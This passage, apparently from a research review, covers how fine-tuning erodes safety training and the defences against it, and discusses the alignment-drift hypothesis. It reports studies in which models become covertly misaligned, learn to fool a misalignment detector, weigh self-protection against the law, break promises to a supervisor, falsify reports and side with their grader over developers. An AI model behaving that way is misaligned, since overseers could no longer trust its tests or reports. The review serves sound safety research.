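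The output penalty discourages useful changes as well as harmful ones. To measure this, Kaczér and colleagues invented algebra problems in which the operators swap meanings, so that a plus sign might stand for multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model to solve 30% to 38% of these problems, but with the penalty it solved at most 1%. The penalty interfered much less with more realistic tasks. With it, accuracy on reading questions in Faroese, a language with few speakers, rose from 41.6% to 44.6%, and accuracy on maths after reinforcement learning fell from 90.7% to 87.7%. Most of these figures come from single runs.

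Kaczér and colleagues also tried preventive steering, which adds an "evil" direction to the model's internal activity during training and removes it afterwards. Because the direction is already present, training is less likely to build it into the weights. This cut misalignment by 97% and didn't interfere with the swapped operators. In reinforcement learning, however, weak steering eliminated the gain in maths accuracy, and stronger steering lowered accuracy to 38%, below the 66% before training.

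A penalty's effect may not last beyond the training run that uses it. Kaczér and colleagues cite work by Anna Soligo and colleagues in which misalignment spread again after a little further training without the penalty.

Penalties do less to preserve refusals during harmless fine-tuning. Bach and colleagues trained three chat models on four tasks in a row: general instructions, school maths, medical questions and reading comprehension. The table shows the harmful-compliance rate on AdvBench, averaged over the four stages.

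| Fine-tuning method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| Output penalty | 33.5% | 43.6% | 17.8% |
| Weight penalty | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
| Separate directions for each task | 16.5% | 23.3% | 6.8% |
| Random selection of examples | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| Selection by gradient | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |

The output penalty hardly helped, probably because harmless training data contains few harmful requests, so a penalty on that data does little to protect the model's replies to them. In Kaczér's experiments, the training data itself contained the bad behaviour, so the penalty could act on it directly.

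Elastic weight consolidation penalises changes to weights that matter for earlier tasks. It halved compliance in Qwen2.5 but had little effect in Llama. Restricting each task to its own directions in weight space worked better. This restriction lowered average task accuracy in Qwen2.5 from 59.1% to 55.7% but raised it in the other two models.

### Choosing the training data

The last row of the table comes from the method Bach and colleagues propose. They measure the length of each training example's gradient, which shows how strongly the example pulls on the weights. They then train only on the fifth of the examples whose gradients are closest to the median length. The examples with the longest gradients are mostly questions with very short expected answers, which clash with a chat model's wordy style.

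A separate test compared copies of Qwen2.5-7B trained on equal numbers of harmless instructions. Training on the examples with the largest gradients raised compliance with harmful requests from 2.1% to 18.4%, while training on examples near the median raised it to 5.8%. The large-gradient examples also left the model's outputs closer to those of its base model and further from those of the original chat model, which supports the idea that ordinary fine-tuning pulls a chat model back towards its pretraining. Shrinking the large gradients did much less, lowering compliance across the four tasks only from 36.7% to 31.2%, so the choice of examples matters as well as how far each one moves the model.

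The selection method takes 51% more computation. Average accuracy rose in both Qwen models and stayed almost the same in Llama. Choosing the examples with the shortest gradients reduced harmful compliance further, to 8.4% in Qwen2.5 and 13.3% in Llama, but lowered task accuracy by one or two points.

Kaczér and colleagues instead add good examples to the customer's data. To find useful ones, they compare how well an aligned model and several misaligned models predict each answer in a large set of harmless conversations:

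score = (L_misaligned − L_aligned) / (L_aligned + ε),

where L is the average loss per token and ε is a small constant that keeps very low losses from dominating. A high score means that misaligned models find a good answer unusually unlikely, so training on it should counteract misalignment. They exclude refusals, which scored highly but made the fine-tuned model's ordinary answers less coherent.

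Adding 5% of such examples reduced misaligned answers to general questions by 94% on average. On medical advice, the rate fell to 1.5%, compared with 4.4% with random examples. The model still learned the swapped operators, and interleaving random good examples didn't reduce what it learned from reinforcement learning on maths. Adding such examples gave the best overall result in the comparison, although the model's answers were less coherent than with the output penalty.

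The defence also left the narrow bad behaviour in place, so the model wrote insecure code about as often as it did without the defence. This was deliberate, because Kaczér and colleagues wanted a method that doesn't block the customer's task. But mixing in good data hid conditional misalignment in the experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, and the questions used to test this defence weren't designed to reveal it.

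### Values from pretraining

If fine-tuning pulls a model back towards its pretraining, values learned in pretraining should be harder to remove than values added at the end of training. One reason to expect this is that pretraining uses much more data. Retraining tests by Deeb and Roger also suggest it, since facts from pretraining survived unlearning far better than facts added by fine-tuning.

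Basin widths give only mixed support to the idea that safety training comes late and leaves a shallower mark. Chen and colleagues found that the safety basin was narrower than the basin for general knowledge in Mistral, which fits this idea, but that the two were equally wide in Llama and Qwen. In models that process images, they found that reading text in a picture had the widest basin and safety had a narrower one.

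These comparisons involve different kinds of knowledge and behaviour, so they can't separate the effects of timing and content. A better experiment would teach the same value to two copies of a model, one during pretraining and one afterwards, until they behaved alike, and then fine-tune both on the same data. Correcting mistakes during pretraining would be expensive, and pretraining's unwanted effects may be just as durable as its intended ones, as with GPT-4o's toxic persona.

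### Larger models

Chen and colleagues expect larger models to be more stable, partly because their basins are wider. They also draw on a theory of extremely wide neural networks, in which the weight change needed to learn a new task shrinks towards zero as the network grows. If basins widen while fine-tuning moves the weights less, fine-tuning should stay inside the basin once models are large enough.

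But if a larger model needs a smaller weight change to learn any new task, it also needs a smaller one to learn to comply with harmful requests. This would fit the results of Hossain and colleagues, who found large models no better protected against tampering. A wider basin also extends the formal guarantee only slightly. Doubling s from 0.003 to 0.006 doubles the distance over which the guaranteed score stays above 0.8, but only from 0.0013 to 0.0026.

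The evidence on how model size affects emergent misalignment is also unclear. Kaczér and colleagues note that insecure code affected GPT-4o much more than the smaller Qwen models in the original study, but that later researchers used a rank-1 adapter to misalign a model with only 0.5 billion weights. Size may also affect how well a defence works. Inoculation prompting prevented misalignment effectively in Kaczér and colleagues' 32-billion-weight model but much less so in their 7-billion-weight one.

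The evidence on the amount of pretraining is also mixed. In Chen's GPT-2 experiment, the basin kept widening as training went on, which suggests that more pretraining makes a model more stable. But Jacob Springer and colleagues concluded in 2025 that too much pretraining makes models less robust to weight noise and harder to fine-tune. Ji and colleagues likewise found that models with more pretraining lost their safety training faster at first. Neither a model's size nor its amount of pretraining is therefore a safe reason to skip a test.

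### How small changes add up

A model may also go through many updates, each too small to matter alone. Suppose it takes 100 steps of equal length. If the directions are random, they are almost perpendicular, and the model ends up about √100 = 10 step-lengths from where it started. If every step points the same way, it ends up 100 step-lengths away. More generally, if any two steps have an average cosine c, the total distance after n steps of length ℓ is

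ℓ · √( n + n(n − 1)c ).

Even a slight common direction eventually accounts for most of the distance travelled. With c = 0.01, the distance after 100 steps is 14 step-lengths, compared with 10 for random steps. After 10,000 steps it is about 1,005, compared with 100. Real updates could share a direction if the training data for each contains ordinary instructions but no refusals, and so pulls the model slightly back towards its pretrained behaviour.

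Small changes in behaviour can add up unnoticed if a developer compares each version only with the one before. For example, accepting any update that raises harmful compliance by less than half a percentage point would allow a rise of almost 10 points over 20 updates. Comparing every version with the original reveals the total change.

Changes don't necessarily build up evenly. When Bach and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on their four tasks in the ordinary way, the medical-question stage alone lowered its maths accuracy by 32.5 points, compared with only 2.5 points with selection by gradient. So several harmless updates in a row are weak evidence that the next will be harmless.

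### The alignment-drift hypothesis

A model may become misaligned even if its developer tests it after every update and rejects any version that fails. In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal describe an alignment-drift hypothesis, which holds that an aligned AI system will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if developers select for alignment, provided that they rely on fixed and unreliable tests.

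A simple calculation shows the idea. Suppose each update has a probability p of making an aligned model misaligned, and the test catches a share c of those cases, which the developer then reverses. If the test never catches the rest later, the probability that the model is misaligned after n updates is

1 − (1 − p(1 − c))ⁿ.

With p = 1% and c = 90%, about 10% of models would be misaligned after 100 updates and 63% after 1,000. This assumes that a misaligned model never becomes aligned again by chance. If it does so with probability r per update, the share of misaligned models settles near a/(a + r), where a = p(1 − c). Here a is 0.1%, so with r = 0.9% the share would level off at about 10%.

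Clymer and colleagues give three premises that together would imply that drift mostly goes in one direction. The premises concern covertly misaligned models, which have dangerous aims but perform as well in training as aligned models.

1. Covertly misaligned models occupy a much larger region of weight space than aligned models.
2. Paths of low loss connect the two regions, so training doesn't keep a model out of the misaligned one.
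3. After enough training steps, a model tends to end up in the larger region, wherever it started.

The low barriers between related fine-tuned models make it plausible that connecting paths exist, at least over short distances. The claim about size is much harder to check. Clymer and colleagues knew of no tests of any of the three claims.

In one of their simulations of this idea, 10,000 agents drifted at different rates, and a test removed the misaligned agents it could detect. New agents inherited their properties from the survivors. The aligned share fell only logarithmically with the number of steps, because the test removed fast drifters first and the remaining agents drifted more slowly. The share fell much faster when few agents were slow drifters at the start.

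In a second simulation, training rewarded a model for passing a misalignment detector. The model gradually learned to bias the detector in its favour, and its real alignment then declined. When fooling the detector reduced the model's ability enough, alignment no longer fell to zero. Whether fooling real detectors would reduce ability this much is an open question.

Their experiment with real models was small. They fine-tuned Llama-3-70B-Instruct on everyday instructions that neither encouraged nor discouraged misalignment, then gave it emails that offered a choice between obeying the law and protecting itself. Its behaviour hardly changed. In GPT-4o-mini, misalignment rose and then fell again, which the hypothesis doesn't predict. The experiment tested only drift without selection, so it doesn't show whether models learn to evade a fixed test.

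Clymer and colleagues raise several objections to the hypothesis themselves. Covert misalignment, like alignment, is a very specific condition, so random changes could destroy either. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model whose developers didn't train it to be harmless or honest, still seems to reason mostly benignly. If training without any selection for alignment easily led to covert misalignment, we would expect its reasoning to be less benign. They conclude that the hypothesis is probably either false or describes a process too slow to matter in practice, though they think it could apply better to more capable systems.

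A reader commenting on their article adds that damage to fine-tuning should normally bring back the base model's behaviour, which may be incoherent but involves no hidden plan. This fits Bach and colleagues' evidence of reversion. The same reader argues that coherent bad behaviour produced by reinforcement learning on task success is not drift, because the training is aimed at something other than alignment.

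### Checkpoints from one training run

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) shows how reward-seeking grows across four checkpoints of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, all saved during one reinforcement-learning run without safety training. Reward-seeking is a model's tendency to do what it expects its grader (the program that scores its replies) to reward, even against the wishes of users or developers.

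Ordinary tests can't detect this when the grader and the developer want the same thing. The researchers therefore fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. In one set, the grader prefers a behaviour f and the developer prefers its opposite. In the other set, these preferences are reversed. The difference

gap = R(grader prefers f) − R(developer prefers f),

where R is how often a copy shows f, measures how far the model sides with the grader.

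In 14 tests of harmless coding-style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, the average gap in the grader's favour grew from early to late checkpoints. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests and uncertain on the other two. The gaps between other authorities, such as users and the law, changed much less. Højmark and colleagues checked whether the trend arose because later checkpoints absorbed the documents better or reasoned for longer, and concluded that neither explained it.

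Honesty showed the same pattern. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish the task. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents: grader rewards finishing the task | Documents: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference in log-odds, which correspond to logit margins, grew from 0.7 to 4.2, so much the same kind of update had a far larger effect on the later checkpoint. The team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), reports the same pattern in a test that pressures the model to falsify official reports.

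These checkpoints are better evidence of directed change than of random drift, because every step of the run rewarded the model for satisfying a grader. They support one part of the drift hypothesis, that selection with an imperfect test can teach a model to satisfy the test. The result comes from one run of one model, and training stage doesn't measure weight distance, so the result doesn't show how small a weight change could have this effect.

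It also complicates the use of honesty tests on successive versions of a model. After training on documents in which the grader rewards honesty, the late checkpoint kept its promise more often than the early one, so a tester who saw only that condition would conclude that the model had become more honest. Højmark and colleagues point out that further training on honest replies might not help, because the model could learn when honesty earns a reward.
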